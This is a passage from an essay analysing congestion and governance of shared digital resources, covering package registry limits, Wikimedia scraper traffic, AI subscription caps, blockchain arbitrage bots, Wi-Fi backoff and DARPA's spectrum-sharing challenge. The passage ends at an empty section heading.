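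Maven Central has graduated sanctions. According to Sonatype's *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits*, an organisation that downloads too much first gets a short block, and if it continues, the blocks grow longer, up to 30 days. Sonatype describes the short blocks as a signal that something needs to change, which is close to how Ostrom came to understand small first fines.

Short blocks often go unnoticed. Sonatype has found that many organisations do nothing until the blocks become disruptive, even though shorter ones have been occurring for some time. A build system may retry until a short block ends without anyone learning of it, whereas a villager who had to hand over cash and sake knew about the fine. For small penalties to work on software, they may have to reach a person, for example through a message to a registered contact, and the steward would need to know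 who the operator is.

Sonatype says its limits slowed Maven Central's growth slightly in 2025. Downloads there grew 19%, compared with 51% at PyPI and 65% at npm. But downloads grew only 17% at NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET software, so Maven Central's slow growth is weak evidence that the limits worked.

A better test came on 28 April 2026, when Maven Central began refusing downloads to Bitrise, a company that runs builds for app developers. The limit made Bitrise, a large user, start caching packages, which years of advice apparently had not done. Its mirror, a store of copies, served the vast majority of its customers' package downloads over the next day and a half, according to Bitrise's *Elevated error rates for Android builds* (2026).

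As a result, builds failed for Bitrise's customers, and some kept failing even when customers followed the instructions for using the mirror. Each customer's use may have been modest, but Sonatype acknowledges that many unrelated customers of one platform can look like a single heavy user. CircleCI's *Build failures for jobs pulling dependencies from Maven Central* reports that customers' builds on CircleCI, a similar service, also failed until Sonatype exempted the company's addresses. The exemption fixed the builds but did not by itself reduce the load.

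### The working group since May 2026

On 6 May 2026, registry operators announced the Sustaining Package Registries Working Group, hosted by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open source projects. The Rust Foundation (2026), a founding member, listed the group's aims as funding models, joint defence against attacks, shared policies and standard terms, and public education.

The group adds a layer above the individual registries, as the eighth principle recommends for large resources. This layer makes sense because one company's builds may draw on several registries at once. But the group is mainly a forum for stewards. Its founders said in their May statement that they wanted to bring commercial users "to the table as paying customers", which is different from giving them a vote on the rules.

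Since May, the group's work has been visible mainly in its members' actions. On 30 July, Packagist launched a sponsorship programme for companies, priced at €2,500 to €8,000 a month. It called the programme a first step towards regular subscriptions for the companies that benefit most, and said it was working out the details with the other registries in the group. According to Packagist's sponsorship page, running Packagist and Composer, the tool that downloads its packages, will cost more than $1 million in 2026. Much of this pays for staff, so caching can reduce only part of the cost.

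Sonatype, which became one of the sponsors, wrote in *Walking the Walk on Package Registry Sustainability* that the group was never meant to impose one funding model on every registry. So far, each registry has decided its own prices and limits.

### Who gets to write the rules

Sonatype's most contested step was to set monthly thresholds for publishing rather than downloading. About 10% of namespaces, the names under which publishers release their packages, account for more than 88% of the files added to Maven Central, according to Sonatype's *Maven Central Publishing Limits*. Sonatype set the thresholds roughly where the top tenth of publishers begins, which in its published figures was 1,167 files, 78 megabytes or 7 releases a month. About one publisher in ten exceeds a threshold set this way, whatever the total load.

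Sonatype's *Open Publishing, Commercial Scale* said that the largest publishers were often big companies, and announced that warnings for exceeding the thresholds would begin on 16 June 2026 and enforcement on 11 August. But some volunteers also exceeded the thresholds, especially those who write libraries in Kotlin, a language related to Java. A Kotlin library that runs on many platforms needs a separate set of files for each. One project had 15 modules, most of them for 14 platforms, with about 50 files for each module on each platform, or about 10,000 files per release.

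In an online discussion with these developers, Fox said it had been a mistake not to exempt more projects before the launch. One developer of an ordinary Java library had counted 49 extra files alongside the one file that users needed. Sonatype required some of them, including documentation files that many publishers left empty. Fox agreed that this requirement made little sense and said the validation rules would change.

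In July, Sonatype's *An Update on Maven Central Publisher Pro* (2026) moved enforcement to 1 October and dropped the thresholds as the main basis for prices. The people subject to the rules had helped to change them, as Ostrom's third principle recommends, but they did so by complaining after the announcement and had no formal say. The system meets the sixth principle, low-cost and local settlement of disputes, even less well, because publishers who want a higher limit or an exemption have to ask the company that set the limit and sells the paid alternative.

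### Why rarely read pages cost more

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, has the same trouble with bots that copy articles and pictures. Many of these bots collect training data for language models. Most are simple scrapers, so their traffic is evidence about automation that serves AI companies, not about AI agents.

*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, April 2025) reported that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown 50% since January 2024, largely because of scrapers. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that was most expensive to serve.

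The difference comes from caching. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres close to readers. If a thousand people in one region read the same article, the first request may travel to a core data centre, and the regional centre can answer the rest. A bot that reads a thousand obscure articles may send all thousand requests to the core. Going by Wikimedia's percentages, a bot's page view causes roughly 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's, though this is only an estimate because bots also request things that don't count as page views.

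The steady load from scrapers also uses up some of the spare capacity that Wikimedia keeps for sudden crowds on its network, which is a congestion resource. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a video of a 1980 debate, which doubled Wikimedia's normal network traffic. A few of its internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Engineers solved the problem by rerouting traffic.

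Petrillo and Müller gave the same percentages in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, presented at an internet standards meeting later in 2025. They added that several teams at one large company might each copy the same data without knowing about the others. Khattar and Kostakis still cited the 50% and 65% figures in *Mining the commons* in March 2026, but those figures describe early 2025 better than the present.

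### The well-behaved bot

Limits on bots can block people who follow the rules. Geneea, a text-analysis company, had kept a mirror of Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, for a few years. It built the mirror from Wikimedia's published bulk copies and then fetched updates. Around the start of 2026, Wikimedia's servers began refusing its steady stream of requests. Geneea's bot gave its name and a contact address, as the policy required, and the company wrote several times to the address in the error message "to no avail", according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wikidata updater from wikidata-query-rdf is blocked*.

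This is one operator's account, and the bot may well have exceeded its limit. But Geneea wanted the mirror so that it could run heavy queries on its own machines instead of Wikimedia's. An operator that gives its name is also easier to limit than an anonymous one. A limit on any one name or address could not stop the scraper that hit GitHub from 600,000 addresses in April 2026. Operators have less reason to identify themselves if doing so leads to throttling and unanswered emails.

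Scrapers that want Wikimedia's pictures may have no approved alternative. A Wikipedia editor, HaeB, pointed out in a comment on the article by Mueller and colleagues that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk copy of its media files for over a decade. Its new bot policy limited media downloads to 25 megabits a second, or about 270 gigabytes a day. If the average file were 4 megabytes, copying all 144 million files at that speed would take nearly six years.

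Müller replied that bulk copies could help researchers and developers but would not necessarily satisfy AI companies. Scrapers often prefer one tool that works on every website, and were copying material that Wikimedia already offered in bulk. Another staff member said the foundation was considering new bulk copies or rate-limited access, and did not intend to block all image downloads.

### Does charging enclose the commons?

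Wikimedia also sells high-volume access to its content through Wikimedia Enterprise, whose customers include Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Khattar and Kostakis think these deals come uncomfortably close to enclosure, in which landowners fenced off common land for private gain. They argue that AI companies turn work that volunteers did for everyone into proprietary products. If Wikimedia came to depend on a few such customers, they could influence its decisions by threatening to leave.

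Khattar and Kostakis favour a levy on heavy commercial use, but think charging becomes enclosure when the terms are secret, a few buyers dominate and the community has no meaningful oversight. Their remedies include capping any one customer's share of the budget and spending some of the income on smaller language editions.

Petrillo and Müller had already made Wikimedia's case for charging in their 2025 talk, under the motto "our content is free, our infrastructure is not". They said heavy users should help pay for the servers, but that putting Wikipedia behind a wall would go against the foundation's mission. Sonatype takes a similar view of Maven Central, which it wants to be "open by design, not open by exhaustion".

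The stewards' distinction between content and the capacity to deliver it holds up reasonably well. One person's copy of an article takes nothing from anyone else, but delivery capacity is limited. Charging for fast delivery therefore needn't restrict access to the article, provided that people can still get a full copy for free in a reasonable time. The missing media copies matter for this reason. HaeB argued that the right to fork, the freedom to copy everything and start a rival site, protects volunteers against a steward that turns bad. A six-year download would leave them with little of that protection in practice for the picture collection.

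Sonatype's fee for publishers is harder to justify as a charge for capacity. From 1 October 2026, an organisation must pay if any package it publishes supports a commercial product, however little it publishes, according to Sonatype's *Clarifying Maven Central Publisher Tiers and Commercial Use* (2026). A company that uploads one small package a year adds almost nothing to the load. Sonatype argues that companies that profit from Maven Central should help sustain it, which fits Ostrom's second principle. But Sonatype both decides which packages are commercial and collects the fee.

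## Computing capacity: AI subscriptions and blockchains

Unlike most package registries, companies that sell AI subscriptions charge their regular users, but a subscriber usually pays the same each month however much computing they use. The processors that run a model can handle only so many requests at once, so a flat price makes them a shared pool. An extra request adds nothing to the subscriber's bill but may delay someone else's request.

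Flat prices suit most online services because a heavy user costs the provider little more than a light one. Lennart Heim, who studies the supply of computing power, explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that AI is different because ten times the use costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Providers also cannot add capacity quickly, because the few factories that can make the chips are fully booked.

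People limit their use without meaning to, because they sleep and need time to read the answers, while an agent can work all night. Suppose 95 of 100 subscribers each use a model for an hour a day, the other five each run one agent nonstop, and an hour of either takes the same amount of computing. The agents account for 120 of the 215 hours used each day, or 56%, but they cause a smaller share of the crowding. If the 95 people spread their use evenly over an eight-hour working day, about 12 of them are active at any moment alongside the five agents, so the agents make up about 30% of the daytime load.

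### Anthropic's weekly caps

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells an AI agent for programmers called Claude Code. In July 2025 it announced weekly limits for subscribers, in addition to existing limits that reset every five hours. In the announcement, which Willison (2025) reposted, Anthropic said that some people ran Claude Code around the clock in the background, and that one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the models on a $200 plan. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

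The limits still allowed heavy use. VentureBeat reported that most subscribers on the largest plan could expect 240–480 hours of Sonnet 4, a mid-sized model, and 24–40 hours of the more powerful Opus 4 each week. A week has 168 hours, so a subscriber could run one Sonnet agent nonstop, and perhaps two. The limits mainly affected people who ran several agents at once or left Opus working all day. These users could buy more usage at the metered rates Anthropic charges software developers.

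Anthropic also complained that some subscribers shared accounts or resold access. Many users replied that the company was punishing everyone for the abuses of a few. But abuse was only part of the problem, since a subscriber who left an agent running overnight also added to the load.

A weekly cap is a crude remedy for congestion because it counts an hour at 3 a.m. the same as an hour at noon. In March 2026, Anthropic made sessions use up their five-hour allowance faster at busy times, giving users a reason to work at other times. According to Scientific American, some heavy users complained of running through five hours' allowance in 20 minutes. Night-time use can still displace the provider's own research and development, which can run on processors that customers leave idle. Heim mentions reports that this work takes around 60% of AI companies' computing.

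### The dispute over OpenClaw

OpenClaw is free software that connects a language model to messaging apps, calendars and other tools, and can run continuously. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and many people ran it on Claude subscriptions. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that a single copy working for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at metered prices, and that an estimated 135,000 copies were running. At even $1,000 each, they would have used $135 million of computing a day, so most copies must have used less than that.

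On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plan limits for OpenClaw, and said it would extend the change to other third-party agent tools. People could still connect these tools to Claude if they paid for what they used, which some said would cost them 10 to 50 times as much. Anthropic gave each subscriber a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

Critics suspected the change had as much to do with competition as with capacity. Steinberger had joined OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, in February. He accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed product and then locking out open source. Claude Code stayed on the flat plans, even though round-the-clock use of it had prompted the weekly caps.

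Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was prioritizing customers of its own products (Axios, *The AI agent buffet is closed*). Anthropic said in an email to customers that the tools put "an outsized strain on our systems" (TechRadar, *Bad news Claude users*, 2026).

VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) gives caching as a more specific reason. An agent typically resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Suppose it takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 words. Without caching, the provider processes 1,000 words at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on, for a total of about 5 million. If it stores and reuses its earlier work, it needs to process only the 100,000 new words in full. Anthropic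 designed its own tools to reuse as much stored work as possible, while tools like OpenClaw often failed to reuse it.

The strain was probably real, since subscribers had been facing tighter limits for weeks before the change. But caching does not fully explain why Anthropic treated its own tools differently from everyone else's. It could have counted computing use against each subscriber's allowance regardless of who wrote the tool, so that subscribers with inefficient tools would have run out sooner. Whatever the motive, the rule gave Claude Code an advantage over its competitors.

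The plan that Anthropic announced in May came closer to such a charge. From 15 June, subscribers were to get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for automated use, to spend at metered rates. The credit covered OpenClaw, and also Claude Code when a script rather than a person was running it. This fits the capacity explanation better than the April rule did. Developers were still unhappy, and one, Theo Browne, said the plan would cut usage through some outside tools by a factor of 25.

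OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, its coding agent, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*. If only one provider restricts use, it risks losing its heaviest users to a rival, although losing them would also relieve the congestion.

### The position at the end of 2026

Anthropic paused the separate credit on the day it was due to start. *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (Anthropic, 2026) said then that scripts and third-party apps still counted toward subscription limits. An update on 7 October said the same of scripts and of agents that people build with Anthropic's software kit, but did not mention third-party apps.

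The rules for outside tools are still unclear. Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, a hostile blog post from July, reproduced a warning in one such tool that Anthropic would bill use of the tool separately and not count it towards the plan. In its documentation, Anthropic also forbids outside developers from offering Claude logins in their own products.

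In May, Anthropic temporarily raised subscribers' weekly limits for Claude Code by 50%. From 14 September, it set them permanently at 25% above the original level. Saini (2026) reports in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* that the company chose this figure after working out how much capacity it could sustainably provide.

By late November, Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* listed several kinds of limit. The $100 Max plan allowed five times as much use as the $20 Pro plan, both per five hours and per week. The $200 Ultra plan allowed ten times as much per week and had no five-hour limit for verified accounts. Pro subscribers paid by use for Fable, Anthropic's strongest public family of models, while Max subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it.

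Max and Ultra also came with $100 and $200 a month, respectively, in credits for metered use. These amounts match those in the paused plan, but the credits add to the subscription rather than replace any of it. An agent that runs on a subscription login still draws on the shared pool.

### Dividing a cluster fairly

A weekly cap limits how much each user takes, but it doesn't determine how to divide the machines among people who want them at the same time. Dividing computing capacity is harder than dividing bandwidth because each task needs several resources at once, such as processors and memory, and the proportions vary between tasks.

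Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues proposed a solution in *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011). A user's dominant resource is the one their tasks need the largest fraction of. Under their rule, the system next runs a task from whichever user has the smallest share of their own dominant resource.

In their example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so B's dominant resource is processors.

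| Step | Next task goes to | A's share of memory | B's share of processors | Processors left | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 22% | 0% | 8 | 14 GB |
| 2 | B | 22% | 33% | 5 | 13 GB |
| 3 | A | 44% | 33% | 4 | 9 GB |
| 4 | B | 44% | 67% | 1 | 8 GB |
| 5 | A | 67% | 67% | 0 | 4 GB |

A runs three tasks and B runs two, and each holds two thirds of the resource they need most. If they had split the cluster equally, each would have had 4.5 processors and 9 GB, so A could have run only two tasks and B only one.

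Lying about needs doesn't help. If A claims to need 2 processors per task instead of 1, the processors run out sooner, and A can run only about 2.25 tasks instead of 3 (allowing fractions of a task). If A instead claims to need only 3 GB per task to get more turns, it receives 3.6 processors but only 10.8 GB, enough memory for 2.7 of its actual tasks.

No other lie would get A more tasks either. To run more than three, A would need more than 12 GB, which is more than two thirds of the memory. Under the rule, B would then get more than two thirds of the processors, which is more than 6. A would need more than 3, so together they would need more than the 9 processors in the cluster.

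Less careful allocation rules encourage users to misrepresent their needs. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave teams their own machines only if the teams kept them busy, so people added infinite loops to their programs to raise usage.

The rule does not protect against a user who lies about who they are. If A opens a second account, the cluster runs four tasks for A's two accounts and only one for B. The rule also ignores past use. An agent alone on the cluster at night can use all of it, and its share falls back to an equal one as its tasks finish and other people's begin. This uses idle capacity better than a weekly cap does. But if a thousand agents join, each existing user's share shrinks towards a thousandth, so someone still has to limit who may join or how much they may use in total.

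### Why trading bots pay to fail

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. It grows in blocks, and each block has room for a limited amount of computation, measured in "gas". Users pay a fee for each unit of gas. Block space is a congestion resource because a crowded block doesn't reduce the capacity of the next one.

Trading bots compete for this space. Many look for arbitrage, the chance to buy a digital token on one exchange and immediately sell it for more on another. An ordinary user's trade can create such a price gap, and the first bot to trade after it takes the profit.

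Many fast blockchains hide pending transactions so that bots cannot jump ahead of users. A bot that profits from price gaps between exchanges therefore cannot see the trade that will open a gap. If it waits for that trade to appear in a block, a competitor will have closed the gap by the next one. So the bot sends transactions without knowing whether a gap exists. Each one checks prices on dozens of exchanges when it runs, trades if it finds a gap, and otherwise stops.

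*MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, a 2025 study by Flashbots, a group that builds auctions for block space, followed one bot on Base, a low-fee chain connected to Ethereum. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is roughly the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order.) The bot made $0.12 on a successful trade that cost $0.02 in fees, and it failed about 350 times for each success. If that trade was typical, the bot profits as long as each failure costs less than about 0.03 cents. Including the failed attempts, each success used about 132 million gas, about 650 times what a simple arbitrage trade needs.

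More bots join as long as this pays. If a block contains a prize worth V and n attempts have an equal chance of winning it, each attempt earns V/n on average. If each attempt costs c in fees, new attempts keep arriving until V/n = c, so there are V/c of them. Halving the fee doubles the number of attempts, and the bots still spend the whole prize on fees. As in Gordon's open fishery, competition uses up the rent, but here it goes into useless price checks instead of surplus boats. This supports the hypothesis that cheaper effort makes overuse worse.

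### Where the new capacity went

Flashbots found that the bots used about 57% of the gas on Optimism, another chain connected to Ethereum, but paid only about 9% of the fees. By those figures, other users paid about 13 times as much per unit of gas. On Base in February 2025, the bots used 56% of the gas and paid 14% of the fees. Two operators generated more than 80% of the bot traffic there, using many separate programs.

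In November 2024, Base handled 15 million gas a second, of which 12 million served users other than these bots. By February it had added another 11 million gas a second of capacity, almost all of which went to bots.

To see how this can happen, suppose each block contains a prize of 60 cents, users want to make 100 − 10p transactions at a price of p cents, and every transaction takes up the same amount of space.

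| Room in the block | Price (cents) | Users' transactions | Bots' attempts | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 5 | 50 | 12 | 19% |
| 110 | 2 | 80 | 30 | 27% |
| 150 | 1 | 90 | 60 | 40% |
| 215 | 0.5 | 95 | 120 | 56% |

The first expansion, from 62 to 110, serves 30 more user transactions and 18 more bot attempts. The last expansion, from 150 to 215, serves 5 more user transactions and 60 more bot attempts. Bots make more attempts each time the price falls, but users eventually run out of transactions they want to make, even at a lower price.

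Flashbots concluded that bots limit how far blockchains can usefully grow, but later evidence is less bleak. In Flashbots' data, the capacity that served other users began to rise again after February 2025, as a craze for trading joke currencies faded. *Blockspace Under Pressure*, by Category Labs, the company that develops the Monad blockchain, compared March 2024 with the peak of bot traffic on Base in April 2025. Gas used by speculative bots grew 122-fold, but gas used for everything else grew 11-fold, so users still benefited from the expansion.

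Category Labs also modelled what happens when demand and capacity grow together. The bots' share rises at first and then levels off, because the prizes grow only about as fast as ordinary trading. In the invented example, if the prize and user demand both double, users and bots also double at any given price, so the bots' share stays the same.

Estimates of the bots' share vary with what researchers count. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* attributes 51% of gas on Base and 55% on Optimism in early 2025 to a common form of arbitrage, including successful trades. On Arbitrum, another such chain, the figure was only 7%. Category Labs puts speculative bots at around a quarter of the gas on both Base and Arbitrum throughout 2025. Flashbots counted transactions that checked prices at least four times and moved no tokens. Wu and Öz note in *To Wait or To Probe* that a failed transaction looks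 the same whether a bot was probing blindly or had spotted a real price gap and traded too late. The totals are therefore uncertain, but all three measurements show a heavy load on Base.

Base tried two remedies. In June 2025 it cut its capacity target from 70 million to 50 million gas per block. Over the next 30 days, gas used by bots fell by 34%, but other use also fell by 24%, a large side effect if the cut caused the whole drop. In December it introduced a minimum fee and then raised it in steps. The bots' share fell from about 26% to under 9% within months, while other use held steady or grew.

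The minimum fee worked as the example suggests. In a block with room for 215 transactions, a 1-cent minimum removes half of the bots' attempts but only 5 of the 95 user transactions.

### Who loses under prices, caps and auctions

In the congestion game, a price, a cap and an auction can all cut ten users' total use from about 91 units to the ideal 50, but they differ in who gets the gain. The right price is 45 per unit, which equals the damage one more unit does to the other nine users.

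| Remedy | Each user keeps | Steward collects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 0 | 826 |
| Cap of 5 each | 250 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Charge of 45 per unit | 25 | 2,250 | 2,500 |
| Auction of 50 units | about 0 | about 2,500 | 2,500 |

The charge leaves every user worse off than the congestion did, unless the steward returns the money or spends it on something users value. In the auction, each unit is worth 50, and competing bidders push the price up to nearly that, so users gain little from buying it. People may therefore have good reason to distrust metering, even when it removes the congestion.

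Real users are not identical, though. A cap treats an hour of urgent work the same as an hour of idle experimentation, so it hurts people with a lot of valuable work. Letting users sell unused allowance, as some fisheries do with quotas, would help them. Heim thinks AI companies have preferred caps to higher prices so that everyone can use the product, but expects prices to rise eventually.

Caps also depend on knowing who holds each account. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that newer accounts may remain under the five-hour limit until Anthropic verifies them, a measure against fraud and abuse. Charging per unit depends less on verification, because a user with five accounts pays the same total for the same usage as a user with one.

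Prices are hardest on people with little money. Hobbyists were among OpenClaw's earliest users, and the April change affected them most. Large companies can misjudge metered bills too. Axios cites a report that Uber and the software company ServiceNow had used up their 2026 AI budgets by May. But metering gives the operator of a wasteful agent a reason to fix it, while a flat price gives no such reason until the agent reaches its cap.

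Auctions work best where one user's gain is another's loss, as with arbitrage. Flashbots proposes letting bots bid openly for the place right after a user's trade. In the invented example, the winner would pay close to 60 cents for one slot, instead of the bots spending a combined 60 cents on 120 attempts. The chain would collect about the same amount and get most of its space back.

However, bots need to see pending trades to bid sensibly, and users could lose money if a bot misused that information. Flashbots wants to confine the bots to protected hardware that lets them trade after a user but not before, so users would have to trust that hardware. An auction also takes time, which limits how fast a chain can produce blocks. And if two operators do dominate the market, there may be too little competition to push bids close to the value of the prize.

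Whoever collects the fees may also have little reason to remove the bots. In Category Labs' model, bots never reduce fee income, and they increase it most under the same conditions in which they harm users most.

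## Radio spectrum: machines that share the airwaves

Radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that wireless devices use, is a congestion resource like block space, but nobody can build more of it. When two nearby devices transmit on the same frequency at the same moment, their signals interfere, and a receiver often cannot separate them. In *SC2 CIL*, Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues found that when two pairs of radios used the same channel, their receivers decoded less than 1% of the packets, or small units of data. The channel works again as soon as one pair stops transmitting.

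Signals weaken with distance, so the same frequency can serve many places at once. Kurien (2018) points out in *DARPA SC2 Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* that networks too far apart to interfere do best by using all the spectrum they can, and need to coordinate only when they come close enough to cause congestion.

Governments license some bands to a single user and leave others unlicensed. In the unlicensed bands that Wi-Fi uses, anyone may transmit with approved equipment below a power limit, and there is no cap on the number of devices.

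### How Wi-Fi devices take turns

A Wi-Fi device listens before it transmits, and if the channel is busy it waits. If every waiting device started the moment the channel fell quiet, their transmissions would collide, so each device draws a random number, typically from 0 to 15. The device counts down by one for every 9 microseconds the channel is idle, pauses while another device transmits, and sends when it reaches zero. If the receiver doesn't acknowledge the data, the device assumes a collision and roughly doubles the range it draws from. This is the same remedy as back-off with a random delay, but manufacturers build it into the equipment.

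Suppose ten devices always have data to send and each transmission lasts 50 slots. A patient device waits 20 slots on average, so it has a 1-in-20 chance of starting in any idle slot. An impatient one waits only 4. For simplicity, no device waits longer after a collision. The table gives the share of time in which data gets through.

| Behaviour | Each patient device | Each impatient device | All ten |
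|---|---|---|---|
| All wait 20 slots | 7.6% | – | 76% |
| One waits 4 slots | 4.6% | 29.4% | 71% |
| All wait 4 slots | – | 2.0% | 20% |

The first device to shorten its waits nearly quadruples its share, and the other nine lose about 40% of theirs. The total barely changes, so a steward who watched only the total would probably miss the change. When all ten shorten their waits, collisions take up 80% of the time and every device does much worse than at the start. But a single device that went back to waiting 20 slots would get a share of only 0.4%, so no device gains by being the first to go back.

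### Catching and punishing short waits

Later versions of the Wi-Fi standard let users change these waits with a simple command, according to *Thwarting Selfish Behavior in 802.11 WLANs* (2013). The paper cites earlier analyses in which networks that don't penalise selfish devices tend towards either great unfairness or collapse, much as in the last two rows of the table.

One short wait doesn't prove cheating, because devices that follow the rules sometimes draw low numbers. But over 100 transmissions, a patient device in the example would almost always average between 14 and 26 slots, so an average of 4 would stand out. *Security and Privacy Issues in Wireless Mesh Networks* (2013) describes a system, DOMINO, that identifies greedy devices without any change to standard access points. It also describes a proposal by Kyasanur and Vaidya in which the receiver chooses the sender's waiting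 time. The receiver can then compare the actual wait with the assigned one and detect cheating sooner. However, this requires a change to the protocol, and a receiver could assign short waits to get its own data faster.

Punishment is harder because there may be no central authority, so the other devices have to do it. Their response must be harsh enough that devices don't gain by cheating, but *Thwarting Selfish Behavior in 802.11 WLANs* warns that if it is too harsh, devices may treat the punishment itself as cheating and punish it in turn, without end. The paper uses stability theory from control engineering to design a response that deters cheating but still dies down.

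### DARPA's test of radios that share

From 2016 to 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge to find out whether radios could divide a band among themselves, second by second, better than people could by assigning frequencies in advance. Much of the detail here comes from *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), the final report by Embedded Intelligence Research, whose team, Zylinium, came third. The report argues that exclusive licences waste spectrum because their holders rarely use it all the time, while unlicensed bands are too unreliable for some purposes.

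The teams' software ran on real radios, but the signals passed through an emulator instead of the air. DARPA wired 128 radios to this emulator, which imitated how signals fade between moving people, vehicles and buildings. In a typical match, five teams with ten radios each shared one band. Each team had to deliver voice calls, video and files at a required speed and delay. It earned points for a task only after meeting that task's requirements for several seconds in a row.

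Scenarios included a wildfire, a crowded shopping mall, and soldiers moving through Austin, Texas. In some, the radios also had to cope with a jammer or avoid interfering with an existing user, such as a satellite receiver. In *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*, Hill describes a "trash compactor" scenario in which the band shrank from 20 megahertz (MHz) to 10 and then 5.

Each team designed its own signals, which other teams' radios could not decode. The teams and DARPA therefore developed a common language called CIL. One radio in each team exchanged messages with the other teams over a separate wired network. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Cooperative/Competitive Dynamic Spectrum Access*, the messages included where the radios were, which frequencies they were using, and how well the team was doing. Teams also announced when and on which frequencies they planned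 to transmit.

Nobody measured how much the language helped in the contest, because DARPA gave teams no way to rerun a match without it. Stojadinovic and colleagues built a simpler test, in which pairs of radios chose at random among 32 channels. With announcements switched on, a pair transmitted with a probability of one half if one other pair had announced the same channel, one third if two others had, and so on. The announcements raised combined throughput by about 5% with 8 pairs and by more than 12% with 40.

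These gains appear to be percentage points of the theoretical maximum. By calculation, 40 pairs choosing blindly would succeed about 29% of the time, and the announcements would raise that to about 43%. This is a large improvement for a crude rule that never moves a pair to an empty channel. Zylinium also reported that the teams' scores improved greatly when its radios took other teams' announcements into account.

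### A score that depended on the weakest team

In the final year, DARPA set a score threshold for each match. In any second when at least one team scored below it, all five teams received the lowest team's score. Otherwise, each team kept its own score.

Suppose the threshold is 50 and the teams are scoring 90, 70, 65, 60 and 30. All of them receive 30. If the leader gives up some channels, and its own score falls to 75 while the weakest team's rises to 52, the leader receives 75, more than double its earlier reward. But it then gains by taking channels back, as long as the weakest team stays at 50 or more. The rule therefore guarantees a minimum for everyone and leaves the teams to compete for the rest.

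A December 2018 event under the previous year's rules offers the clearest comparison with fixed allocation. *Jammers, wildfires and malls* (Hill, 2018) reports that each team first ran its network in its own 5 MHz, alongside four other networks. DARPA then removed the divisions. A team won only if its network and the four others all beat their earlier results. Each team had five attempts, and 6 of the 15 teams succeeded. Sharing can therefore leave every network better off than fixed shares, but most teams could not yet achieve this.

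Hill reported a more impressive figure from the October 2019 final, where competitors fitted 3.5 times as many signals into the band as existing methods do. This figure is hard to weigh without details of the comparison. DARPA (2019) said the final was further proof that such networks could beat fixed allocation. GatorWings, a University of Florida team, won the $2 million first prize by one point.

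GatorWings switched from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most, to hand-written rules. Shea (2020), one of the team's leaders, explains in the presentation *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* that rival teams changed their strategies so fast in the last few weeks that the trained algorithm could not keep up. Although DARPA credited the team's success partly to reinforcement learning, the switch makes the contest evidence about bots rather than AI agents.

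### Would the radios cooperate without the rule?

The radios' behaviour closely followed the scoring. Purdue University's *Adaptive Wireless Networks for Spectrally Efficient Communication* (2020) describes a radio from the contest's second year that was designed mainly to improve the result of whichever team was doing worst, because that year's scoring rewarded it.

In the final year, Zylinium's radios monitored the weakest team's reported score. In one practice match with 20 MHz available, they normally used 7 MHz. They expanded to 17 MHz when the weakest team reached three quarters of the threshold, and cut back when its score fell again. GatorWings' radios followed similar hand-written rules, giving up channels when rivals were struggling and taking more once every rival had passed the threshold.

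The paper *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020), by another competitor, says the thresholds meant no team could win by greed alone. This was less true in the last round, where prizes depended on a team's rank in each match. Zylinium's report points out that a team that jammed everyone else would at worst draw, and that the rules rewarded "even outright jamming". Zylinium blames its third place partly on realising too late how aggressive the others would be.

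Shea lists "channels to jam" among the things GatorWings' radio could adapt, and he concludes in his presentation that "reward structure drives spectrum sharing behaviors". In its announcement, DARPA credited the top three teams with collaborating skilfully. Both accounts can be right, since a radio could help its rivals up to the threshold and work against them beyond it. This wasn't a clean experiment, because the teams also improved their radios from year to year.

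Some cooperation would probably survive without the rule. A collision usually harms both sides, so even a selfish radio benefits from announcing where it will transmit and avoiding channels already in use. But it has no such reason to give up a useful channel so that a weaker network can reach its minimum. It might also send false information, for instance by announcing more channels than it needs, to keep others away. DARPA checked some of the teams' reports, but let any team above the threshold hide its true score.

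Outside a contest, a phone company's income doesn't depend on how well its weakest competitor is doing. Shea lists incentives and enforcement among the problems the challenge left unsolved.

### The Citizens Broadband Radio Service

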